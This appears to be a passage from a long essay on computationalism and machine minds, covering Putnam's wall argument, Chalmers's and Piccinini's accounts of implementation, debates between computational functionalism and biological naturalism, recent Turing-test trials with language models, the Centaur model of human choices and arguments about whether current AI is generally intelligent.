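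The parallel seriously weakens the Chinese room argument, which depends on our intuitions about a process far too large and slow to picture. Searle insisted that speed is irrelevant to thinking, just as the imaginary critic insists that frequency is irrelevant to light. But the parallel doesn't support the claim that running the right program is enough for a mind. Maxwell's equations explained how light behaves, and nobody has a comparable theory of how symbols come to mean something. The Churchlands themselves doubted that classical AI would produce a thinking machine.

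Searle could also reply that magnets push and pull things, whereas a formal program, he wrote, has no causal powers except to produce its own next state when it runs. David Chalmers parodies this kind of argument by reasoning that following a recipe cannot produce a crumbly cake, because recipes are purely formal and nothing formal is crumbly. A recipe on paper causes nothing, and neither does a program in a book, but a computer running the program is a physical object with causes and effects inside it. However, a recipe specifies ingredients, while a program does not specify what the computer should be made of, and Searle and Chalmers disagree about whether that omission matters.

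### Can a wall run a program?

Chalmers's reply depends on a real difference between things that run a certain program and things that don't. The definition of a Turing machine does not supply one, because it is given in terms of states and symbols, not physical objects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one early answer, now called the "simple mapping account", came from Hilary Putnam's work. On this account, a physical system carries out a computation if we can match its physical states with the computation's states so that both change in the same order.

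On this account, far too many things run programs. In his 1990 address, Searle said that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of moving molecules in the wall has the same structure as the program. A big enough wall would run every program, including any that the brain runs.

Putnam had already offered a proof of something similar in his book *Representation and Reality* (1988). He argued that every ordinary open system, meaning one that outside influences can reach, realises every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a machine with a finite table of states and no tape, like Turing's wheel. Putnam assumed that an open system is never in exactly the same physical state twice, since changing signals from its surroundings, such as light and gravity, keep altering it. Take a wall, and divide six minutes of its history into six periods. Call its physical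 condition in the first period w1, in the second w2, and so on. If nobody touches the lever, the wheel goes through its three states in turn, and we can label the wall to match:

| Period | Condition of the wall | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | w1 | q1 |
| 2 | w2 | q2 |
| 3 | w3 | q3 |
| 4 | w4 | q1 |
| 5 | w5 | q2 |
| 6 | w6 | q3 |

We define q1 as "being in w1 or w4", q2 as "being in w2 or w5", and q3 as "being in w3 or w6". With these definitions, the wall goes from q1 to q2 to q3 and back to q1, as the wheel does. The laws of physics take the wall from each condition to the next, so Putnam thought one could even say that each state causes the next. The same method works for any other automaton, because we can choose whatever labels we need.

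If this is all that running a program involves, the sufficiency claim is absurd, since every wall would have every kind of mind. It would also weaken the explanation claim, because computing would no longer distinguish brains from walls.

Putnam's theorem covers automata without inputs or outputs. A wall does not type answers, so it cannot count as running a program for conversation. But Putnam argued that anything that gives the right outputs for its inputs realises every automaton with the same inputs and outputs, because we can label its inner states as we like. If so, functionalism would reduce to behaviourism, and Block's lookup machine would count as having the same inner organisation as Aunt Bertha.

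### Parts, causes and mistakes

Chalmers replied that a system implements a program only if it does what the program specifies and would also have done so had the inputs been different. Turing's wheel has a lever, and if someone had put the lever on in the first period, the wheel would have stayed in q1. Nothing about the wall corresponds to the lever. Whatever anyone did, the wall would have gone on to a new condition that we had not labelled in advance.

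This requirement rules out Putnam's labels, but Chalmers found that it isn't strict enough for automata without inputs. If a rock contains a clock, so that it never repeats a state, and a dial with enough settings, we can label its states so that all its transitions match the automaton's, including those that could have happened but didn't.

Chalmers therefore added a requirement about parts. Turing's 1948 report describes a network of five units, which has 32 possible patterns of 0s and 1s. If we treated each pattern as a single state without parts, the rock with the dial could implement the network. Chalmers requires five separate physical parts, one for each unit. The fifth part must respond to the second part and to itself, because the fifth unit does. Under one fixed way of reading each part, each of the 32 patterns must also lead to the correct next pattern. We could pick five patches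 of a wall, but we have no reason to expect them to affect one another like this. For a network as large as a brain, the chance that an ordinary wall would qualify is negligible.

On this account everything still performs some computation, if only a trivial one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some people find this too permissive. This consequence does little to weaken the sufficiency claim. Chalmers can accept that a rock performs a very simple computation because he thinks only very complicated ones are enough for a mind.

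Searle thought that a stricter definition of computation, one that mentioned causes, might well exclude the wall. His deeper objection was that nothing is a symbol because of its physics alone. A voltage counts as a 1 only because somebody uses it as a 1, so nobody could discover that the brain is a computer in the way they could discover that the heart is a pump.

Gualtiero Piccinini's "mechanistic account" is partly an answer to this. Piccinini starts with mechanisms whose parts have functions, such as the digestive system. On this account, a mechanism computes if its function is to process states by a rule that depends only on certain differences between them, not on what they are made of. Gears, voltages and beads can therefore all be used to add. The stomach does not compute in this sense, because its work depends on the chemistry of food. Searle had warned that if a program between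 the right inputs and outputs were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too. Both Chalmers and Piccinini can reply that a stomach does not run a program for understanding Chinese.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions another advantage of the mechanistic account, that it makes sense of mistakes. If someone enters 34,957 + 70,764 into a faulty calculator and it prints 105,621, a purely causal account implies that it has correctly computed some other function. Piccinini can say that it was supposed to add and failed, but only if there is a fact about what it was supposed to do. A calculator's makers decide what it is supposed to do. For an organ, the usual answer is that it is supposed to do what natural selection favoured it for doing. This seems to be a historical fact that does not depend on an observer, although Searle denied even that.

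Some philosophers hold that computing means processing representations, or, in Jerry Fodor's slogan, that there is "no computation without representation". If they are right, Searle was wrong to describe a running program as purely formal. But this would not help his opponents much, because the representations would need a source of meaning before the computing could start.

These accounts support the explanation claim more than the sufficiency claim. They allow a scientist to say that a brain computes and a wall doesn't, and to be right or wrong about which computation the brain performs. To show that the computation is enough for a mind, Chalmers needs the further premise that mental properties depend only on how a system's parts affect one another. Piccinini's account has no such premise, and he leaves open the possibility that some aspects of the mind are computational while consciousness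 is not.

### Replacing a brain cell by cell

Since 2025, much of the argument over whether the right program is enough for a mind has been about consciousness. In Thomas Nagel's phrase, a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. Turing set the subject aside in 1950 to avoid taking a position on it. In this debate, "computational functionalism" is the view that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness.

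Chalmers's best-known argument in its favour asks us to imagine that surgeons replace a person's brain cells one at a time with silicon parts. Each part responds to every signal exactly as the old cell did, so the person behaves as before and still says "that's bright red" when they see a tomato. If silicon cannot support consciousness, the person's experience must either vanish suddenly when a single cell is replaced, or fade while they insist that it is as vivid as ever. Chalmers finds both very hard to believe, and concludes that the experience would stay the same.

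In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth (2025) collects several objections to this argument. Ned Block thinks it begs the question, because if consciousness depends on the material, it would change during the operation, and the person might not notice. Others doubt that the replacement parts could exist. Rosa Cao gives the example of nitric oxide, a chemical messenger that passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon cell would have to detect it at a vast number of places. Some nerve cells also seem to fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of harmful chemicals. If no silicon part could do everything a cell does, the person's behaviour would change, and the argument depends on it staying the same.

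Block's objection is fair, but accepting it means accepting that people could be badly wrong about their own present experience. The practical objections show that a replacement would have to do much more than pass on electrical signals, but not that each of these extra details matters for consciousness. Ordinary brains stay conscious while their chemistry varies a good deal. Chalmers's argument supports the sufficiency claim only if a program can capture everything relevant that the cells do. Otherwise it supports a non-computational functionalism, which Seth regards as a serious possibility.

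### Consciousness and being alive

Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, prefers "biological naturalism", Searle's name for his own view that consciousness is a feature of the brain's biology. In Seth's version, only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them.

Seth points out that simulating something is certain to produce the real thing only if the thing is itself a computation. A computer that simulates a calculation really does calculate, but nothing gets wet inside a computer that simulates rain. Whether a simulated brain would be conscious therefore depends on whether computation is enough for consciousness, which is what the two sides disagree about. Neither the possibility of simulating a brain nor the rain example settles whether a computer could be conscious.

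He also draws on what the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calls "mortal computation". Ordinary software is immortal because it can move to a new machine when the old one breaks. It can do this because engineers use energy to keep every 1 a 1 and every 0 a 0. Brains use very little energy, so if they compute, their computations are probably tied to the particular cells that carry them out. This is a reason to doubt that anyone could copy a person's mind onto a laptop. But it concerns how brains work, so it bears on the explanation claim and leaves open whether a different, portable computation might also be enough for consciousness.

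The positive case for biological naturalism starts from predictive processing, a theory of perception which holds that the brain constantly predicts the signals it will receive and corrects its guesses, and that we experience its current best guess. Seth argues that the brain applies the same method to the body, though more to keep things such as blood pressure within safe limits than to find out what is there. Emotions and moods, which feel good or bad, may be our experience of this regulation. Even single cells work to stay alive, continually rebuilding their own parts and maintaining the boundary between themselves and their surroundings. Biologists call this autopoiesis, or self-production, and ordinary computers don't do it.

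The last step of the argument is the weakest. Staying alive plausibly shapes *human* experience, but it doesn't follow that only living things can have experiences of any kind. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the more biological approach but thinks Seth's reliance on predictive processing is "probably a wrong turn". Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems.

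Schwitzgebel (2026), in *The Appeal of (Semi-?) Biological Naturalism about Consciousness*, presses both difficulties. He imagines a solar-powered robot that looks for sunlight, checks its own parts for defects, orders replacements and installs them. It maintains itself and its boundary, so it seems minimally autopoietic. Seth replied that the robot depends on ready-made components, and that a robot which could build its parts from raw materials would be much closer to a living thing than any existing machine. Schwitzgebel answers that people also depend on ready-made components, such as vitamins and some amino acids, so the difference is one of degree. He adds that nobody has given a rigorous argument that consciousness needs autopoiesis. The second point seems more serious, because Seth can accept a sliding scale between machines and organisms.

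Seth may not need to prove that life is necessary for consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that he distinguishes computational functionalism, a claim about what is *sufficient* for consciousness, from biological naturalism, a claim about what is *necessary*. He thinks that if computational functionalism is false, this is very likely enough to rule out consciousness in ordinary digital computers. This reasoning also has a gap. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out that someone could reject computational functionalism and still believe that a digital machine would be conscious if its hardware had the right architecture.

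### Who has to prove what?

Supporters of computational functionalism have not proved their view either. In *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis*, Fitz (2025) calls consciousness a "substrate-free functional property" of certain computational systems, but offers this as a starting point for research. In a 2023 report, nineteen researchers, including Schwitzgebel (2025), found that, according to many mainstream scientific theories, there are "no obvious technological barriers" to building conscious AI. As Seth notes, they explicitly considered only theories that assume computational functionalism, so their finding cannot show that the view is true.

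Each side has tried to put the burden of proof on the other. Schwitzgebel asks us to picture two systems that learn, talk, cooperate and plan equally well, and thinks that anyone who says only one of them is conscious must give an argument for it. *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* (Seth, Block and Tononi, 2026), published in *Nature* in October, concludes that "silicon-based AI is unlikely to be or become conscious", however intelligent it is, and that researchers should treat this as the default. On Giulio Tononi's own theory, consciousness depends on the physical pattern of causes inside a system, so a conventional computer could simulate a conscious brain without being conscious.

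Fleming (2026) replied on 1 December in *Unconscious by default?*. He objects that Seth, Block and Tononi define intelligence so broadly, as "doing, or performing functions", that anything a scientist could measure in a machine counts as intelligence. Because they also warn against mistaking intelligence for consciousness, no experiment could count in favour of a conscious machine on their terms. Fleming points out that the science of human consciousness has progressed by comparing conscious with unconscious processing, and has connected consciousness with particular functions, such as making information available throughout the brain and judging one's own performance. Whether these functions need biological details is a question to investigate.

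Fleming is right that a definition should not decide the matter. Researchers can use his method to connect these functions with consciousness in people because they already take people to be conscious and can ask them what they experienced. But to apply the results to a machine, they have to assume that the connection holds wherever the functions occur, and biological naturalists reject that assumption.

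*What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) proposes a compromise, which is to use biology as a guide to the kinds of information processing that are crucial for consciousness. This would give both sides something to test, since researchers could look for biological processes that change what people experience and then ask what those processes do. It would not test the strongest form of biological naturalism, which holds that life itself is what matters. Suppose someone could stop a person's nerve cells from maintaining themselves for an hour without changing any of the signals they send. If the strongest form is right, the person might lose consciousness but would still talk and say that they felt perfectly normal.

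## What do machines that win the game show about human minds?

Turing wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his forecast would come from doing the experiment. For decades no program could win the game, but large language models changed that. They are networks trained on enormous quantities of text to predict how a passage will continue, then trained further to be good at conversation.

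### Five minutes with a person and a program

The best-known trial, Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), kept close to the 1950 arrangement. An interrogator questioned a person and a program at the same time for up to five minutes. The players were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played four rounds as the interrogator and four as the hidden human. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

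The programs were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, and Weizenbaum's ELIZA from the 1960s. Jones and Bergen told the three language models that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human. In some games, Jones and Bergen also told GPT-4.5 or LLaMa to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They chose this persona after trying five sets of instructions and seven models.

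Jones and Bergen reported how often interrogators mistook each program for the human. Turing's forecast was about how often interrogators would be right, so the table gives the percentage of correct verdicts:

| Program | Undergraduates | Prolific participants | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 31 | 24 | 27 |
| LLaMa with persona | 55 | 35 | 44 |
| LLaMa without persona | 74 | 53 | 62 |
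| GPT-4.5 without persona | 72 | 58 | 65 |
| ELIZA | 82 | 73 | 77 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 83 | 75 | 78 |

Turing predicted that by about 2000, interrogators would be right at most 70 per cent of the time. Against GPT-4.5 with the persona, they were right 27 per cent of the time, so the prediction came true about 25 years late. But it was not very demanding, since even ELIZA missed it by only three percentage points among the Prolific participants.

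Jones and Bergen used a stricter standard, under which a program passes if interrogators do no better than guessing. They included ELIZA to check that interrogators were trying, since those who weren't would have done badly against it too. Both models passed with the persona. Without it, both failed with the undergraduates, and the Prolific participants' results were not clearly different from guessing.

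Interrogators judged GPT-4.5, rather than the real person, to be the human 73 per cent of the time, far more often than chance would predict. They would have been right that often if they had reversed every verdict, so GPT-4.5 was distinguishable from a person. Jones and Bergen suggest that interrogators compare each player with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and that a program can fit this idea better than a real person does. They add that the human players might have done as well if told to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

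Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games. Only 12 per cent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, like the chess problem and the addition in Turing's sample. One of the more reliable reasons for calling a player human was that the player did not know something. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game now tests how humanlike a program seems more than how intelligent it is. This seems right, at least for the game as these interrogators played it.

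### Longer games and harder judges

Five-minute games may be too short. In the first trials, interrogators did better against LLaMa when the games lasted longer. Jones and Bergen therefore ran 396 more games of exactly fifteen minutes each. They used GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Interrogators were right 41 per cent of the time against GPT-5, 44 per cent against LLaMa and 83 per cent against ELIZA. Exchanging more messages did not help them.

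An earlier trial had the opposite result. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with no time limit, in which 97 per cent of interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo as the machine. Having no time limit may have helped them, but the fifteen-minute games suggest that the choice of model and its instructions mattered more.

In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen ran a trial in Finnish with GPT-5.2 (*Cultural Competence in Context*, 2026). They expected the model to fail because it had probably learned from much less Finnish than English, and because everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, and judges asked about five questions on average. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The sample is small, and judges could be right over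 60 per cent of the time in a larger one, but even that would be within Turing's forecast.

Judges who relied on style, especially colloquial Finnish, were wrong more often than right. Those who probed the known weaknesses of language models did better. Segersven and Henttonen had removed one clue by telling the model to write roughly as many words as the human player.

In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen remarked that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that takes. The Finnish trial also bears on this doubt. Segersven and Henttonen gave the model the same description of the game that the human players received and asked it to write its own instructions, rather than writing a persona for it. GPT-5.2, at least, seems to have worked out what to do.

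Jones and Bergen used ordinary people as interrogators and suggest that experts in AI or psychology might do better. Experts in the topic of conversation can also be hard to fool. Segersven and Arminen (2025), in *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?*, tested a model on rock climbing. According to Segersven and Henttonen, the model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

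Close friends are another kind of expert. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a program to imitate one of themselves, using ten years of that person's messages. Friends and colleagues picked the real person over the program in 13 of 20 games. When the program competed against a friend who was also pretending to be that person, the judges picked the program in 7 of 10 games. Neither result differs reliably from chance, so the trial mainly shows that this harder version of the game is now worth running.

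Passing was also harder in speech. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 2,968 judgements of conversations with nine systems that talk aloud, and none of the systems passed. Turing's game excluded voices, so this result is not evidence against his forecast.

Together these trials give the simulation claim the experimental support that Turing lacked. Programmed digital computers can reproduce typed human conversation well enough that ordinary interrogators do no better than chance at telling them from humans in games of five or fifteen minutes. There is less evidence that they can do this in hour-long games or against determined experts.

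### What the judges missed

An interrogator may fail to tell a machine from a person because their answers do not differ, or because the interrogator misses the difference. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, found a way to separate these explanations. They collected answers from people and from GPT-4 or GPT-5 to questions about short stories involving lies, irony and misunderstandings. Then they showed judges one human answer and one machine answer to the same story. More than 3,800 people took part in the experiments.

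People could still pick out GPT-5's answers more often than chance, but found this harder than with GPT-4's. A simple statistical model could tell human and machine answers apart about 92 per cent of the time, using a dozen features such as length, spelling mistakes and punctuation. GPT-5 was also a much better judge than people. It correctly treated heavy punctuation and repetition as signs of a machine, and typing errors as signs of a person.

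The experiment used single answers, not conversations, so the same features might not give away a model playing the imitation game with a persona. But it shows that people's failure to notice a difference is poor evidence that there is none. This matters little for the simulation claim, since Turing asked only for a machine that could mislead a human interrogator. It matters more for the argument that a winning machine must work as people do because it behaves exactly as they do.

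### Equal scores, different workings

Jones and Bergen's trial gives another reason to doubt that argument, because the scores were a poor guide to how the programs worked. ELIZA, which relies on stock replies, and GPT-4o, a huge trained network, scored almost the same. GPT-4.5 scored very differently with and without the persona, although the trained network was the same.

Winning the game rules out some methods, as Shieber's calculation about memorising machines shows, but ELIZA's loss doesn't show that only a program that thinks like a person could win. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and their training rewards any method that predicts it well. They might have ended up with something like the human method, or with another one that produces similar sentences.

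To support the explanation claim, researchers need evidence about the processes in people. They can compare a machine's processing with the steps people take, how long those steps take, the mistakes people make when tired or distracted, and the activity of their nerve cells. Newell and Simon did some of this with people who thought aloud.

### Predicting people's choices

Psychologists have recently tried a kind of imitation that is closer to the explanation claim. In *Centaur* (2024; final version in *Nature*, 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues tried to predict what people choose in psychology experiments. They further trained Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion adjustable numbers, on Psych-101, a collection of experiments covering about 60,000 people, 160 tasks and more than 10 million choices.

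Each experiment is written out in ordinary language. For example, a person might choose repeatedly between two slot machines, X and Y. The text would describe her choosing X and winning 3 points, then choosing Y and winning 8. Centaur takes this text as input and outputs a probability that she will choose Y again. Training adjusts Centaur's connections to raise the probability it gives to what the person actually did.

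Binz and colleagues then tested Centaur on people whose choices it had not seen. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) reports that it predicted better than all the best specialised models, each designed by psychologists for a single task. It also handled some changes to the tasks, such as a new cover story. The extra training made its internal states more similar to recordings of human brain activity, even though that training used only people's choices.

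Centaur's developers first presented it as a unified model of human cognition, but made a more cautious claim in *Nature*. Orr and colleagues, several of whom have built cognitive theories, think Centaur leads away from a unified theory of cognition and towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions whether reproducing human behaviour shows that a model shares the mechanisms behind it.

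The slot machine example illustrates what critics think is missing, which is an account of how the person chooses. She may keep a running average for each machine and choose the higher one, or she may simply return to a machine after a big win and leave it after a small one. Both theories predict that she will choose Y next, but they differ about what she remembers and what she would do after a long run of big wins from X followed by a small one. Centaur might predict her choice correctly in both situations without anyone learning which method she uses, or whether Centaur uses either of them.

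The critics are right that prediction is not explanation. A harbour master with good records can predict tomorrow's tide without knowing anything about the moon's gravity. But those records would still be useful to someone with a theory of gravity. Similarly, if a program predicts people's choices better than the best theory does, those choices contain some regularity the theory has missed, and researchers can look for it.

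The match with brain activity is more relevant to the explanation claim because it concerns what happens inside people, but it is still weak evidence. Someone choosing between slot machines must keep track of what each has paid, and any system that predicts her choices probably must too. Its states may therefore resemble hers in some respects even if the two use the information quite differently. A stronger test would change a process inside the model, predict the effect on people of changing the corresponding brain process, and then check that prediction.

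### A theorem about learning to be human

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues argue that even if human thinking is computation, it does not follow that engineers with enough data and computers could build a human-like mind. They regard computationalism as a useful idea for cognitive science. They also accept that a computer might have a human-like mind in principle, but argue that finding the program might take more time than anyone will ever have.

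They define a problem called AI-by-Learning. An engineer can collect any number of examples of situations, each paired with suitable behaviour. The task is to find a program, within a set length limit, that behaves suitably in new situations of the same kind. The program only has to do slightly better than one that picks its behaviour at random.

According to their "Ingenia theorem", no efficient method solves this problem in general. "Efficient" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. The theorem relies on a widely held but unproved assumption that some puzzles whose solutions are easy to check can't be solved efficiently, even by a computer that can toss coins. An efficient method for AI-by-Learning would make it possible to solve those puzzles efficiently, which contradicts the assumption.

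*Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* concludes that any AI systems engineers build in the short run are "at best decoys", and that people who mistake them for minds will form a distorted picture of their own minds. On this view, a machine that wins the imitation game has only looked human in the situations that interrogators happened to try.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) identifies a gap in the proof. The conclusion is about human behaviour, but the proof allows the examples to come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. Some such sources are extremely hard to learn from, and Turing meant his unpredictable program on the Manchester computer to be one of them. A method must work on programs like that if it is to work for every source, but not if it only has to learn human behaviour,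 unless human behaviour is equally hard to predict.

This objection looks decisive against the theorem as a result about human-like AI. To repair the proof, someone would have to say exactly what makes behaviour human-like, show that learning it is hard, and account for the fact that real learning systems find some patterns much more easily than others. Language models clearly do far better than chance at continuing human conversations, so at least part of human behaviour is learnable. *Barriers* claims only that nobody has proved that engineers can't succeed in learning the rest.

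The distinction behind the theorem holds without the proof. A program for a human mind could exist even if nobody could find it, so computationalism could still be true if engineers never managed to copy a human mind. Children do learn to behave like people, but unlike machines, they start with a human brain.

### Intelligence without a human mechanism

Others think the machines have already done enough to count as intelligent. In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues answered yes to the question in their title, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* Two of the four are philosophers, one is a computer scientist, and one, Leon Bergen, is a linguist (not the Bergen of the Turing-test trial). Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that, by reasonable standards, "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent."

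Chen and colleagues use three levels of evidence, which Johnson describes in a University of California article. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation, which is roughly what the imitation game tests. The second includes winning gold medals in olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several subjects. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they do not require because very few people achieve it. They judged that the leading models of early 2026 had reached the first two levels.

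They argue that we judge other people this way, inferring their general intelligence from what they can do across many subjects. The argument is reasonable, and much stronger than one based on the imitation game alone, because a program cannot solve hard mathematical problems by imitating how an introverted teenager talks. They treat good performance as evidence, as Moor does in his reading of the game.

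Van Rooij and colleagues would answer that a machine can be impressive and still be a decoy. But the two groups are partly asking different questions. Van Rooij and colleagues ask whether a system has a mind like ours, while Chen and colleagues ask whether it is generally intelligent, which they think doesn't require many of the qualities we associate with human thinking. A machine could be generally intelligent by their standards even if its internal workings were quite unlike a person's.

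For this reason their conclusion, even if correct, does not support the explanation claim. It would show that at least one kind of computation is enough for general intelligence, which would answer critics who think intelligence requires something no computer can do. It would also make it more plausible that brains compute, since computing would be a known way of being intelligent. But a language model learns from far more text than any person could read in a lifetime, so there is no reason to assume people become intelligent in the same way.
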